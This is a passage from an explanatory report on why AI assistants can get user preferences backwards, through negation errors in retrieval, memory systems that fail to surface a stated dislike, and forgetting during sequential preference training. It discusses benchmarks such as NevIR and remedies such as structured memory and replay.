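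An assistant can get a user's preference backwards when its memory contains both "I dislike jazz" and the opposite statement, perhaps because the user has changed their mind or was describing a friend. The assistant may retrieve only the wrong statement, or treat the two as duplicates and delete the right one. Retrieving "I dislike jazz" does no harm by itself, because the assistant reads the whole sentence.

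*NevIR* (2023) tested how well retrievers handle negation. Each retriever ranked two documents that differ only in a negation, for two queries that each match a different document. A retriever gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing scores 25%, and a retriever that ignores negation scores 0% because it ranks the same document first both times. Cross-encoders, which read the query and document together, did slightly better than chance. All other types did worse, including those that turn each text into a separate vector. A score below chance on this test is therefore a sign of ignoring negation rather than systematically reversing it.

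van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments with newer retrievers and a second benchmark of queries that exclude something. Only cross-encoders and language models that rank a whole list of results did reasonably well on both. Training on examples with negation also helped in the original study. A memory system could therefore use fast vector search to collect candidates and a slower model to check what they mean. These benchmarks use general documents, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often an assistant recommends what a user has said they dislike.

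Memory systems can also fail to retrieve a dislike. In a case from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only one, which keeps its notes in a file, showed it to the assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol. Systems that repeatedly compress a long history also tend to lose material from the middle, according to *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

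HabitusMem is designed to prevent such errors by storing each preference with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether the user has since replaced or withdrawn it. This format improved accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 points over plain notes from an otherwise similar system, and Lu and colleagues say it still handles withdrawn preferences imperfectly.

### Training on new preferences

Preferences stored in a model's weights can also weaken when developers train it on new ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset to train models for harmlessness and then helpfulness, or in the reverse order. It measured preferences relative to the original model. Harmlessness training gave harmless answers an average margin of 0.93, and later helpfulness training reduced it to 0.71. After both stages, accuracy on the earlier goal was 61.4% in one order and 55.4% in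 the other. Both figures are above 50%, which is neutral on this measure, so the earlier preferences had weakened but not reversed.

The result closest to a reversal came after the first stage, when the model had been trained only on harmlessness. Its accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons was 38.1%, well below chance. The conflict between HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels is a more likely cause than forgetting, because the model had not yet been trained on helpfulness in this experiment. Training on helpfulness then raised accuracy to 57.8%.

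Studies of how models forget other skills suggest what makes forgetting worse. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a retrained model and its starting point predicts how much the model forgets, and that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting on newer tasks involving images and text. They point out that the usual KL penalty compares the models only on inputs from the current task, so it doesn't directly prevent drift on earlier tasks. Neither study tested whether preferences reverse.

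Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing some old data into the new training, a method called replay. *COPR* (2024) trained language models on a series of preference tasks, and measured forgetting fell from 0.041 with 1% replay to 0.019 with 10%.

Replaying a few earlier comparisons can be enough to keep a learner from getting a preference backwards. In the example with short and long answers, the learner that kept only the last 20 comparisons would need 13 typical ones from the first 80 to bring its estimate for short answers back above 50%. But if the user had come to prefer long answers, those 13 comparisons would make the estimate wrong.
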